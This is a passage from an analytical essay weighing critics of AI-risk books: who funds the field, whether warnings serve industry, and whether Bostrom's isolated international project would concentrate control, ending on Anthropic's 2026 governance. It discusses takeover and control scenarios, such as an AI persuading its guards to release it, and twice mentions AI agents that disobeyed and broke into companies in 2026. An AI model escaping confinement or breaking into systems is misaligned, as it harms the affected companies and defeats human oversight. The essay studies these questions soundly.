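4. So their worry is no evidence that superintelligence is dangerous.

Critics sometimes slide from here to the stronger conclusion that superintelligence is not dangerous, which doesn't follow.

The opening premise fits the four authors better than it fits their admirers. All four are white men with posts at famous universities. Lee calls the movement mostly white and mostly male, but also names Andrew Yang and Hillary Clinton among the politicians it alarmed.

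### O'Neil's four kinds of futurist

Crawford had only hinted at this argument in 2016, when she remarked that the biggest threat to affluent white men was perhaps an artificial apex predator, a comment Boing Boing reprinted. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, developed the argument in *Know Thy Futurist*, an October 2017 essay in Boston Review. She sorted futurists by whether the future worries them and whether they believe in a singularity, a moment when technology improves so fast that it transforms existence.

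| Singularity? | Worried? | Examples | O'Neil's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The inventor Ray Kurzweil; planners of floating cities outside any government; investors in living forever | Very rich, mostly white men who have never been oppressed |
| Yes | Yes | Yudkowsky's followers, some effective altruists, Bostrom's institute and, with hesitation, Musk | Mostly men; sympathetic, but "woefully simplistic" about current problems |
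| No | No | Paid speakers at technology conferences; a credit card company's futurist | More women; a sales force for corporate visions |
| No | Yes | O'Neil herself | Mostly women, gay men and people of color, with little money or influence |

O'Neil aimed the line about never having been oppressed only at people who welcome the singularity. Bostrom and his readers belong with the believers who worry about it, and her complaint about them is partly about their reasoning. She quoted a claim from his institute's website that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. She thought people who make such calculations ignore how hard it is to quantify suffering. She wrote that cynics might suspect Musk of hoping to sell his services as a mediator between people and the machines.

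She concluded that it makes no difference to the average person whether a superintelligence or Starbucks' scheduling software keeps them in "wage slavery". In her worst case, capitalism continues with ever larger tools and no skeptics among the elite.

Scott Alexander replied within a week, in Slate Star Codex's *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future*. He made five objections:

- O'Neil describes who the futurists are and never argues about whether a singularity will happen or whether the future will be good.
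- Many of the technologies she associates with the singularity, such as medical treatments and transfusions of young blood, have little to do with it.
- All of her examples of legitimate worries are forms of algorithmic bias, while she lists better medicine among the hobbies of rich white men, as if nobody else fell ill.
- The four groups are mostly allies, or even the same people.
- If a singularity goes badly, the average person will notice, because the average person will be dead.

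He compared her to Samuel Madden, an Irish clergyman who in 1733 published a novel set in 1999, in which technology had not advanced and Catholics were still villains.

Alexander's first objection is nearly right. O'Neil gives reasons to worry about the present, such as personality tests that reject qualified job applicants, but none of them bears on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. Alexander's last objection also succeeds. A worker who cannot appeal against a bad schedule has much the same problem whatever kind of machine made it, but that problem is different from extinction.

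He was less persuasive about the alliance. He pointed out that people mainly interested in superintelligence organized the Asilomar conference, gave algorithmic bias plenty of time there, and signed principles that covered both subjects. But signing a joint statement with the people in O'Neil's own group, who were complaining about money and influence, required little of them. He also mentioned that Jed McCaleb, the founder of a Bitcoin exchange, had given $500,000 to MIRI. That gift links cryptocurrency to superintelligence, but it does nothing for O'Neil's group.

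*Defense against discourse*, another reply to O'Neil, was kinder. Its author had once found it inexplicable that critics ignored futurists' arguments, but had come to think it "sad but reasonable". Someone who takes an argument for a sales pitch has no duty to refute it line by line, but will learn nothing from it if it is true.

### Intelligence and the right to rule

Cave put the debunking charge in historical context, arguing that people have used the word "intelligence" since ancient Greece to justify who rules whom, so the word is not neutral. Aristotle held that men with more reason were born to command and that those who lacked it were slaves by nature. The idea became less influential under Christianity, which put piety above cleverness, and returned when European states wanted to justify their empires.

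In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", tried to prove that mental ability is inherited and determines success. American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. In 1923 one of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank what he called the Nordic race at the top and Black Americans at the bottom. Brigham eventually admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

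Cave thought this history made the fear of superintelligence easier to understand. People who grow up believing that the clever are natural masters will expect clever machines to enslave them. Affluent white men have the most to lose, since superior intelligence was long the excuse for their privileges. They must either hand those privileges to the machines or give up the ideology that justified them. People those men already dominate might be less concerned.

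The history is sound, but its connection to the four books is conjecture, and Cave cites no survey showing that marginalized people fear superintelligence less. He also conflates two beliefs that the books distinguish. Aristotle claimed that the intelligent *ought* to rule, whereas Bostrom claims that a superintelligence might be *able* to, and under the orthogonality thesis its intelligence would not make its goals any better. A follower of Aristotle would have to welcome such a machine. In terms of Cave's dilemma, Bostrom has already given up the ideology. Cave cautioned that racist uses of intelligence tests do not discredit the whole science of measuring intelligence, and the same caution applies to arguments about intelligent machines.

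Lee ended *The Singularity Prophets* by arguing that technology executives and engineers, as the public began to hold them to account, presented the machines as the great enemy, "just human enough to bear the blame". An intelligence explosion threatens a Google executive and a Mechanical Turk worker equally, so talking about it hides the conflict between them. Lee quotes Bostrom's picture of humanity as a school bus full of quarrelling children, speeding down a mountain with nobody in the driver's seat. The picture suits his case because it presents the danger as nobody's fault.

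Still, calling an AI dangerous does not excuse the company responsible for it. The AI agents that broke into companies in 2026 were disobedient, but OpenAI and Anthropic had also failed to isolate them.

Lee's evidence that executives were shifting blame rests mostly on timing. He thought it no coincidence that talk of superintelligence caught on just as machine learning was spreading into everyday life. But better machine learning would have led to both more harm and more talk of superintelligence even if nobody was shifting blame, because it gave companies more ways to harm people and gave everyone more reason to wonder how far the technology might go. Lee also quotes a 1951 lecture in which Alan Turing, who had no AI company to protect, said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. Turing held the same beliefs as the futurists O'Neil distrusted, but as a gay man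 whom Britain prosecuted for homosexuality the following year, he had a social position more like that of the futurists she trusted.

### Musk's and Thiel's money

Readers can check who paid for what in the funders' records. In January 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico, Musk committed $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, whose president was Tegmark, for research on keeping AI beneficial. The institute distributed the money in two rounds.

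| Round | Amount | Source | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2015 | About $7 million announced | Musk, up to $6 million; Open Philanthropy, $1,186,000 | 37 teams, from nearly 300 applicants |
| July 2018 | $2 million | Musk | Ten projects |

The figures for the first round come from Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, and from Open Philanthropy, which paid for good proposals that Musk's share would not cover. The figures for the second round come from Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, a later record, lists a total of $6.5 million for the first round. By subtraction, the two rounds used about $7.3 million to $8 million of Musk's money, which leaves at least $2 million that they do not account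 for.

The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a research center on AI policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. Russell led another funded project. Three of the four authors therefore either received some of this money or ran the organization that awarded it. MIRI also received a share. The institute also funded work on human power and its abuse, including a study of who is liable when autonomous machines cause harm and $136,000 for research on keeping weapons under human control. In 2018 it gave $276,000 to a program on the governance of AI.

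Belief in the danger of AI came before Musk's money and attracted it. Bostrom had been warning about superintelligence since at least 2003. In 2014, Tegmark and Russell joined Stephen Hawking and the physicist Frank Wilczek in a newspaper article warning that creating AI might be the last big event in human history. Musk made his commitment in January 2015, and Bostrom's book, which he had endorsed, helped to persuade him.

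The investor Peter Thiel began giving much earlier. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates his first donations to between 2004 and 2009, and *Top Contributors*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), puts the Thiel Foundation's gifts at $1,627,000 in total. MIRI had published its first plans for a friendly AI before he became a donor, so his money was not the source of the idea either. But the institute was small and obscure, and his support may have helped to keep it going until Bostrom made its concerns famous. Thiel, who had complained that people think far too much about climate change and far too little about AI, was also one of the people Lee had in mind.

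Funding can also influence which questions researchers study. In its 2015 call for proposals, the Future of Life Institute expected to spend about half the money on computer science, a fifth on policy, and 15 percent on law, ethics and economics together. It gave priority to keeping AI beneficial even if it came to "greatly supersede current capabilities". The sample questions covered privacy under surveillance and a ban on some autonomous weapons, but none was about who should own powerful AI or how to restrain the companies building it. One suggested test of a good policy was whether it avoided stifling desirable technology. The institute also repeated, almost word for word, a claim from the 2014 article Cave criticizes, that everything civilization offers is a product of human intelligence. Cave objected that this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent, including altruism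 and leadership.

Open Philanthropy had a related worry, listing "counterproductive regulation" among the risks of funding the field, though it expected grants like this one to make such regulation less likely. Dario Amodei, one of its advisers, helped review the applications and later co-founded Anthropic. None of this is sinister, since the institute meant to support work that ordinary funders would not, and people who fear bad regulation may be right. But a researcher who wanted to study how to break up Google would have found little encouragement in the call.

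### When a speaker's interests matter

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he discovered the ring structure of benzene in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but experiments have since confirmed that benzene is a ring. Likewise, a billionaire's fear of superintelligence could be correct even if he fears it only because he has nothing else to fear.

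A speaker's interests do matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word for something. Probability theory shows how much:

odds after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a one in ten chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that superintelligence would be disastrous. An expert with nothing to gain would give a warning 60 percent of the time if the danger were real and 20 percent of the time if it were not, so the expert's warning triples the odds to 3 to 9, or a one in four chance. An investor who profits from alarm would give the same warning 90 percent of the time in either case, so the investor's warning leaves the odds at 1 to 9. Showing that the person giving a warning profits from it can therefore make the warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot make the danger less likely than it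 seemed before the warning.

Only some of the books' claims depend on this kind of trust. Anyone can examine the instrumental convergence thesis without knowing who Bostrom is or who pays him. But Ord's one-in-ten estimate of the risk from unaligned AI is a personal judgement, and a reader who cannot reconstruct it has good reason to ask about his friends and career.

Interests also affect what people overlook, and the critics have a better case here. In his account of the control problem, for instance, Bostrom offers the public little protection from a project's sponsor. Someone wrongly flagged by police software might have noticed this gap sooner. It is not a fallacy to look for such gaps by asking who wrote the book, as long as the critic then checks the text.

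The same reasoning applies to the critics. Times Higher Education's *Kate Crawford* lists Crawford as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft, which later put $13 billion into OpenAI. A hostile reader could say that her employer benefits when people stop worrying about very powerful AI. But she also criticized the kinds of systems that technology companies sell, and her employer doesn't change the quality of her evidence about biased software. Cave fits the theory even less well. He criticized the ideas of people who had helped raise the money for his center, and whose own center had Musk as an adviser, according to CSER (2015).

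### When AI companies gave the warning

In 2017 Chiang argued that technology companies were not spreading fear of AI on purpose, citing Zuckerberg's relaxed attitude to it. That became harder to argue in May 2023, when The New York Times reported that industry leaders had warned of a "risk of extinction" from AI. Flux (2023) complained that the newspaper was drawing attention away from AI's part in present oppression and toward a hypothetical apocalypse. Crawford had already made this complaint, but now the people giving the warning ran the companies that the critics wanted to restrain.

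O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, gave the fullest version of the new argument in *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay in the magazine Noema. O'Sullivan argued that executives who warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology cast themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment, little regulation and few decision-makers. Each company can also defend its haste by pointing to a less careful rival, and a safety team that publishes papers on preventing extinction makes ordinary regulation look trivial.

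His best example is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023, when the board tried to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, over concerns about his candor. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. O'Sullivan concluded that it was really about profit and had never been about saving humanity. The episode shows that a board set up to restrain a company could not do so once its staff and main investor objected, but it doesn't show that Altman's warnings were false. If they were true, the board's failure to restrain the company would be even more alarming.

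This version of the debunking charge is stronger than O'Neil's because it identifies a direct financial interest. An investor may pay more for a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention. But a company that calls its product deadly also invites the government to regulate it. O'Sullivan's own example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, whose strictest obligations fell on the developers of the largest models. These developers had to give the federal government technical information and show that their models stayed within safety limits. An industry hoping for minimal regulation might have done better to say nothing, though it may have hoped for rules that large companies could afford and small ones could not. Since companies have motives both to warn of danger and to keep quiet, outsiders can learn little about the danger from a chief executive's warning and should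 look at the arguments and the machines instead.

O'Sullivan distinguished the books from the use that companies make of them. He credited Bostrom with organizing incoherent fears into a rigorous framework, and wrote that such ideas become distorted once they enter politics and business. Bostrom is not responsible for every executive who quotes him. He wanted projects with many sponsors and gains that everybody shared, but the executives took other ideas from him.

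O'Sullivan was more critical of the community that produced the ideas. He wrote that the circle around Yudkowsky practised an extreme rationalism that preferred thought experiments to data, and he compared its writings to medieval theology, though he conceded that they had clarified questions of control. This criticism concerns a method of reasoning, so it would apply to the books whoever had written them. He also argued that the ideas spread because effective altruists funded them and brought them to people in power, and that experts had never broadly agreed that the ideas were urgent. The movement funded research centers and encouraged its members to take jobs in governments and AI laboratories.

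MIRI's list of donors gives this some support. Open Philanthropy has given it $15.9 million, nearly three times as much as the next largest donor and almost ten times as much as Thiel's foundation. The Future of Life Institute has given it $412,252, and Jaan Tallinn, one of that institute's founders, has given $1.6 million. When a few donors pay for much of a field, its members' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. Two experts like the one in the example above, who reached the same view separately, would each triple a reader's odds, multiplying them by nine in total. If a donor had hired both because they already held that view, the second expert's agreement might add almost nothing to the first's. However, the field's donors do not simply represent the AI industry. The Future of Life Institute now refuses money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence,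 including Musk's.

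## The argument that a closed AI project would concentrate control

The charge that a closed AI project would concentrate control applies whether or not the people who warned about superintelligence had anything to gain, because it concerns what they wanted done about the danger. Ben Goertzel made this charge against Bostrom in 2015, based on a passage near the end of *Superintelligence* about an international project to build a superintelligent machine. He read the passage as a plan to entrust the most powerful technology in history to a few people under guard. Bostrom's text is more tentative than that, but it gives critics good reasons to worry.

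### The isolated scientists on page 253

Before the passage, Bostrom lists ways developers could collaborate. Rival teams could pool their work, companies could merge or invest in one another, and states could join in a large scientific project, as they did for the physics laboratory CERN and the International Space Station. He thinks a superintelligence project would be harder to organize than these because of its implications for national security. It would have to be "an extremely tightly controlled joint enterprise" rather than an open academic one. The scientists might have to live in physical isolation until they finished, with one carefully vetted channel to the outside world. Bostrom adds that such security might be nearly unattainable at present, but that better lie detection and surveillance could make it feasible later this century.

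Bostrom is describing how tightly he thinks states would have to control a joint project to build a safe superintelligence, not saying that they should start one. He gives reasons against a formal project for now. States would be unlikely to agree to one before they took superintelligence seriously, and it might speed up AI when the world needed time to work on the control problem. For the present, he recommends the common good principle, which does not require a laboratory. Still, a reader could fairly infer that he would accept the isolated project if the time came, since he raises no objection to it on behalf of the scientists or anybody else.

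Bostrom then distinguishes the people who do the work from those who decide its aims. A broad collaboration, he writes, means only that "many people would have a say in the project's aims", so a small staff can serve a large public. In principle, all of humanity could sponsor the project through the United Nations General Assembly, and the project could employ a single scientist.

A city can watch its building go up, but Bostrom does not explain how the General Assembly would find out whether the scientist was following its instructions. The isolation that protected the project's secrets would also prevent its sponsors from seeing the work, and whoever controlled the only channel of communication would decide what they heard. The General Assembly is also made up of governments, some of which rule without the consent of their people.

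Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bostrom considers such dangers. If the intelligence explosion is fast and nobody collaborates, he expects a single project to pull ahead and form a singleton. Collaboration could prevent this. Several projects might advance in step so that none gets a decisive lead, or a group of nations might build a superintelligence together and refuse to let the project become a world government. A joint project might therefore concentrate power less than a race would.

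In another endnote he warns that oversight by one government could let that nation, a political elite or "a few self-serving agency personnel" keep all the gains. He thinks this would be worse than having "unaccountable altruists" ensure that everybody benefits. That ranking of outcomes is hard to dispute, but it is much less useful for designing institutions, because nobody can tell in advance which unaccountable people will turn out to be altruists.

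### Goertzel and Tsegaye on the chosen few

Goertzel wrote as a competitor of sorts. He was leading OpenCog, an open-source project to build artificial general intelligence, and strict limits on who may build AI would have shut it down. He agreed with Bostrom that superintelligence was possible and might follow human-level AI within years. What he rejected was an attitude he called "Friendly AI vanguardism", after Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence that is safe for people. Put together with an objection he quotes from Hruy Tsegaye, an Ethiopian writer and developer of educational technology, the argument in Goertzel's 2015 review runs:

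1. If making a superintelligence safe is extraordinarily hard, only a few exceptionally able people with the right goals can be trusted to try.
2. Anybody else who tries puts the whole world at risk, so governments have to restrict the work to those few.
3. The few then have sole charge of a technology that can overpower everyone else.
4. Somebody will command the few, most likely whoever has the guns and the money.
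5. So whoever commands the few will command everyone.

Tsegaye supplied the argument's last three steps. He called the restriction of AI to a chosen few "the highway to tyranny" and asked, "who will control these few?" He expected the restriction to lead to AI destroying most of humanity on behalf of the few, rather than to the public being safe from AI. He had written about what advanced technology would mean for Africa, and he considered the proposal from the perspective of people unlikely to be among the chosen.

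Bostrom's book gives some support to the opening step. Goertzel quotes a passage in which Bostrom suggests that progress on the control problem may depend on extreme intellectual ability, with little role for trial and error. In an endnote that Goertzel does not mention, Bostrom reports his impression that people seriously interested in the problem come disproportionately from one extreme end of the range of intelligence. He predicts that if the field becomes fashionable, it will be "flooded with mediocrities and cranks".

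The book gives the second step much less support. In his abstract, Goertzel writes that Bostrom wants AI development heavily regulated and perhaps restricted to government-approved researchers. In the body of the review, he concedes that Bostrom "does not come right out and say" that a small vanguard should build the machine, but adds that he almost does. Goertzel cites Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, for the more extreme view. As far as he could tell, its informal plan in its early years was to gather brilliant people to build a friendly AI in secret, which fits the charge of vanguardism better than page 253 does.

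The argument also moves too quickly from the difficulty of the work to the conclusion that the few people able to do it would hold power. Heart surgery needs rare skill, yet hospitals answer to regulators who could not perform it. Bostrom's distinction between doing the work and setting its aims is meant to allow for this kind of oversight. But a regulator can track how many of a surgeon's patients die and suspend the surgeon. The sponsors of a superintelligence might get no second chance, so they would need to understand what its developers were doing before the work was finished.

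In a comment in *Superintelligence 28*, a reader who worked as a software developer proposed that one core team write all the code while outside teams watched, learned how it worked and looked for flaws. The model was a company that wrote software for the space shuttle and employed people to find others' mistakes. Such inspectors would know enough to tell the sponsors when something was wrong. They would also know enough to build their own AI, which would weaken the core team's monopoly and make secrets harder to keep. Bostrom's single channel and the reader's inspectors reflect different judgments about whether it is worse for knowledge to leak or for the public to remain ignorant.

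*Superintelligence 28* also records a more basic doubt from Miles Brundage. A secretive international project makes sense if a small team might suddenly succeed, but much less sense if building AI takes long, incremental work. Scientists might accept isolation for three years, as many did during the Second World War, but probably not for thirty. The claim that trial and error cannot help with control also looks weaker now, since researchers at Anthropic learn why their models misbehave by rerunning them under changed conditions.

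Goertzel doubted that governments could enforce a restriction anyway. Nuclear weapons need special materials and expensive machinery and have no obvious commercial use, yet the world has struggled to limit them. He thought AI needed no such materials or machinery, and that everybody could profit from it. He was right that profit would make restraint difficult, but wrong about the machinery, because the leading systems of 2026 depend on enormous data centers that a government can easily find.

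### The AGI Nanny

Goertzel's own proposal is hard to reconcile with his criticism. A few pages before he attacks the vanguard, he rejects the idea of stopping dangerous technologies altogether, because that would require a global police state, which would be ethically questionable and probably would not work. He then suggests that an artificial general intelligence could serve for a time as a "nanny", keeping people from destroying themselves with technology while more advanced AI developed at a measured pace. He admits that this AGI Nanny would in a sense be a police state too, but thinks compassion and an end to material scarcity would make it very different from those of the past.

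Tsegaye's question applies to the nanny as much as to Bostrom's scientists, because somebody has to decide which technologies it forbids and when people are ready to do without it. Goertzel thinks something like the nanny might emerge partly on its own from software that lets people across the internet watch one another. In that case nobody would have chosen its aims. He could answer that an open project would at least let many people help build it. But a nanny that forbids dangerous technology must also be able to stop its rivals, including other open projects, so power would be concentrated once it began work, even if many volunteers had written the code.

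Goertzel concedes that the argument has holes, and says only that Bostrom's has more and bigger ones. His inconsistency leaves Bostrom open to the charge of concentrating control. It also suggests that anyone who thinks one careless group could destroy the world will find the charge hard to escape, because preventing that seems to require an authority that no group can resist.

### Gillis on controlling the jailers

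The anarchist writer William Gillis tried to do without such an authority. He counts Bostrom among his favourite academic philosophers, and his 2018 review praises *Superintelligence* for its breadth and speed. But he objects to the idea of control itself. He wrote that "the means to enslave an AI are inevitably means to enslave humans", and gave the example of the people who would guard the machine.

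Engineers who confine a superintelligence might worry that it will talk its guards into releasing it. They could alter the guards' minds so that no argument would persuade them. But the AI might persuade the engineers too, so they would need more guards, altered in the same way, with orders to stop the engineers from releasing it. Each precaution against the AI adds a restraint on people, until they are as confined as the AI. Nobody has proposed anything so extreme, but the scientists Bostrom describes, who are isolated and monitored with the help of lie detectors, have already lost much of their freedom for the sake of controlling a machine they have not yet built.

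Gillis thought that an apparatus of control could outlast its purpose. A conscious AI tyrant would at least extend its own freedom, but the apparatus might continue indefinitely with nobody inside it free to want anything else. Gillis wanted Bostrom and his colleagues to ask how to resist AI rather than how to control it. He reasoned that anyone trying to take over the world, human or machine, needs an accurate idea of who might notice, as well as secrecy, because others will attack a project that they catch in time. He therefore argued that a society should reward people for sharing their discoveries and impose "severe sanctions on anything that looks like a pathway to uncontested power".

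This rule improves on everything the four books proposed because it treats a dictator with an obedient AI and an AI that no one controls as the same kind of threat. But it would be hard to enforce. Gillis wanted a world without governments, where sanctions would be largely cultural. Disapproval, leaks and boycotts may deter a company that needs customers and staff, but they would hardly stop a well-armed group with its own data center, particularly one that had replaced most of its staff with AI. An organization strong enough to search every data center would itself be much closer to uncontested power.

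Gillis also relied on the limits of computation. He argued that human beings are so complicated that even a superintelligence would have to guess what they will do, and some of its guesses would be wrong. A "superintelligent Stalin" could not plan an economy to everybody's satisfaction, just as it could not crack certain codes. That may be true, but a conqueror does not have to satisfy anybody. Stalin himself understood his subjects poorly and still ruled until he died. Gillis also doubted that AI could simply hack its way into systems, because hacking often takes some understanding of the people who wrote the software. But AI agents broke into companies in 2026, so they evidently understood enough to do it.

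### Taking over the world first

While Gillis feared what the controllers might become, Maciej Cegłowski thought that some of them had wanted power from the beginning. In the "Megalomania" section of his Idle Words talk, he said that believers treat the prospect of an AI takeover as a "justification for why intelligent people should try to take over the world first", so that they can fix it before a machine breaks it. He quoted Joi Ito, then head of the MIT Media Lab, who had told Barack Obama that the mostly white young men building AI hoped it would spare them "all the messy stuff like politics and society". Cegłowski added that his industry was full of rich men who thought they were Batman, and that none of them wanted a secondary role.

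He was mocking a line of reasoning that a decent person could follow. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence, and whoever builds it first will decide what happens next, then people who trust themselves more than their rivals should try to be first. The argument fails when the rivals reason the same way. If five groups each believe they are the most trustworthy, at least four of them are wrong, but all five will rush to be first.

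Bostrom also saw this flaw. An endnote to his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers whether an unusually altruistic group should keep less conscientious outsiders away from its work. He warned that most groups will probably think themselves exceptionally altruistic and careful "whether or not they really are so", so the argument could easily support rationalizations. The warning would have been equally useful in the book, beside the remark about unaccountable altruists.

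MIRI mainly treated Cegłowski's complaint about megalomania as an engineering issue. It agreed that huge amounts of power are at stake and that people should eventually use AI to improve the lives of all sentient beings. But it thought developers would do great harm if they set overly ambitious tasks for the first system smarter than themselves. It said they should begin with modest goals, which are easier to get right and less dangerous if developers make mistakes. It replied to the complaint about heroes that it wanted a larger share of researchers to work on the problem, and that it did not matter who got the credit.

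By 2017, MIRI was publicly asking for more people to help, which a secret vanguard would not do. Goertzel had already written that the institute had matured a great deal since the days when, as he recalled, admirers said Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make AI friendly. But MIRI's advice about modest goals does not address who sets them. A company could ask its first superintelligence only for a better computer chip, then for a better factory, and then for a plan to outmaneuver its competitors. Each task might be limited, and the company might complete them all safely without needing anyone else's consent.

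### Would open development spread power?

If the danger is that only a few people will have AI, an obvious remedy is to give it to everyone. OpenAI promised something like this when it began in 2015. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk, one of its founders, said that the best defense against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have "AI superpower". Goertzel had the same hope for OpenCog. He recognised that somebody could copy its code and build killer robots, but expected the project to gain from the insight of the whole world. He also thought that open development would lead to several AIs of similar strength, which would have to cooperate. He wrote that it was debatable whether this would prevent disasters better than a single project, but guessed that it would.

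Bostrom examined the remedy of openness in his 2017 paper, by which he meant mainly publishing research and releasing software code as promptly as possible. He distinguished the control problem from what he called the political problem, which is how to get the people and institutions that AI has made powerful to use it for the common good. This definition covers conflicts between a project's sponsor and the public, which the two problems of agency in his book had left out. He expected openness to do more good than harm in the near future, because it lets more people use what already exists, but thought it could later make control harder.

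His main reason is that openness reduces the front-runner's lead. Suppose a developer has a working superintelligence and needs six more months to make it safe. With a long lead, the developer can wait. If everybody has the same code, a less careful rival will finish during those six months. The developer faces the same problem if the safe version runs a hundred times more slowly than the unsafe one. In his book's model of a race, too, the danger rises with the number of competitors.

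On the political problem he partly agreed with Musk. Openness makes it less likely that one developer will pull far enough ahead to keep all the benefits. But who gains from it depends on what is in short supply. If the scarce thing is computing power, free code is of most use to those who can afford to run it, and influence over the future will follow existing wealth and political power. If the scarce thing is ideas, openness helps small groups, as a simple model in one of his endnotes shows. Suppose that an AI requires k key ideas and that each researcher finds any one of them at a rate r per year. The chance that n researchers find them all within y years is

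(1 − e^(−rny))^k.

Suppose the rate is 0.1, the time is one year and three ideas are missing. A lone researcher then has less than one chance in a thousand of finding them all, while a team of ten has about one in four, nearly 300 times as much. If everybody publishes and only one idea is still missing, the lone researcher's chance rises to almost 10 percent and the team's to 63 percent, less than seven times as much. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it plausibly suggests that secrecy favours large organizations, while openness gives a few people in a garage a reasonable chance of finding the last idea. If that idea sets off an intelligence explosion, those few people could take control of the future. An open policy intended to prevent a takeover by a small group might then make one easier.

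Bostrom also doubted that many AIs would keep one another in check. He observed that rivalry among modern humans did not protect the other human species that once shared the planet with them. AIs built from the same public code might all have the same defect. Even if the AIs did maintain a balance of power, people might be like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to attach themselves to a strong state and hope that it won.

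Bostrom's overall judgement depends on how he ranks the danger of a monopoly against the danger of having no central authority. He called it attractive that openness makes a monopoly less likely, but it also makes a singleton less likely. He thought this might be catastrophic, because a world without any central authority might be unable to stop somebody from releasing, say, a cheap engineered microbe. He concluded that, for avoiding existential risk, the effect of a closer race on the political problem seemed bad on balance. He added in an endnote that the race looks better to anybody who cares mainly about people alive today, since it raises the chance that they will all get a share. A reader could therefore accept every step of his analysis and still side with Musk. Tsegaye presumably would, because he feared control by a few people more than disorder.

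Bostrom favoured partial openness. He thought developers should share their safety techniques and be frank about their goals, plans and governance, while perhaps keeping the most dangerous technical details private. He wanted outsiders to help with safety because developers can fool themselves about it more easily than about performance, where failures are obvious. This is a much better answer to Tsegaye than the one on page 253, since outsiders could supervise the project's aims without being able to copy its machine, although the project would still have to tell them the truth.

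Bostrom considered the possibility of releasing code in the early years, when this does little harm, and stopping when AI becomes dangerous. He wrote that if a developer can reverse its policy of openness, the policy "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI". OpenAI, for example, no longer releases the code of its leading models, and the many people whom Musk had wanted to empower could not hold it to its original aim. Its reasons may have been good ones, including some of Bostrom's, but a promise to share that lasts only until AI becomes powerful gives the public no share of powerful AI.

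### Who controls leading AI in 2026?

No international project of isolated scientists exists. In 2015 Goertzel thought one very unlikely and expected large companies to lead instead, naming Google, Baidu, Facebook and IBM. He was right about the kind of organization, though his list did not include Anthropic or OpenAI, two of the most important companies of 2026. Garfinkle (2026) reported in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first* that Anthropic took the first formal step towards selling shares to the public in June, in a race with OpenAI to reach the stock market. Garfinkle put Anthropic's value at $965 billion. Both companies keep the code of their best models secret but still compete hard, so secrecy has not given either the comfortable lead that Bostrom thought a careful developer would need.

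Anthropic's founders planned to keep control of the company after its IPO through shares with extra votes. The seven founders hold roughly equal stakes, and without special voting rights even their combined stake would give them only a limited say, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Such shares are common among technology companies. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half the votes at Meta with less than 15 percent of its shares, and SpaceX gave Musk shares with extra votes before it went public in June. Anthropic also has a long-term trust that helps choose its board, and the trustees get no shares in the company. When news of the plan came out, it was not clear how many votes the founders' shares would carry or how the founders and the trust would divide power.

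| Arrangement | Who builds the AI | Who has a say in its aims | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's international project | Possibly one isolated scientist | In principle, all of humanity | The sponsors, if they know what is happening |
| Fully open development | Anybody with enough computing power | Each developer | Hardly anybody |
| Anthropic under its 2026 plan | The company's staff | Mainly seven founders and a trust | The company, or a government with the legal power to block a release |

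Anthropic's plan almost reverses Bostrom's design, in which very few people would do the work and everyone would have a say in it. Anthropic has a large staff and plans to offer the public a share of the profits, but a handful of people keep most of the say. This has a respectable purpose, since shareholders who could outvote the founders might press for faster releases. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted that the company's legal form requires it to balance shareholders' interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust is a further check, because its trustees own no shares that would gain from a hasty release. But outsiders who think the founders and trustees have struck the wrong balance have no vote to remove them. This may reassure anyone who shares Bostrom's hope for unaccountable altruists, though Tsegaye would want to know who controls the seven.

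The United States government may supply part of the answer. On June 2, Axios reported that President Trump had yet to issue an executive order on AI that could require companies such as Anthropic to show regulators new models before release. Regulators could then object before the public got a model. But early access would not by itself let them stop it, and the company would already have built the model and could be using it in its own work.

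A government that could block releases would be a stronger check on the founders, whatever their share of the vote. But it would answer only to the voters of one country, and people elsewhere who might be equally affected would have no say. Bostrom's endnote on oversight by a single government addresses this danger. Still, companies and officials do not always want the same thing. Anthropic had recently quarrelled with the Pentagon, and Axios described the dispute as unresolved, which suggests that neither side simply commands the other.

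These facts make the original charge of concentrating control harder to press against Bostrom. Goertzel found the isolated project sinister compared with an open community of volunteers and researchers. The actual alternative turned out to be a few competing companies, and on paper the project would give more people a say than those companies do. But it would also end competition. In 2026 an engineer who objects to what one company is doing can leave for another, and a customer or a government can buy from its rival. They would lose these options under a single worldwide project, or if one company pulled far enough ahead of the rest.

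## Surveillance and global policing as a remedy

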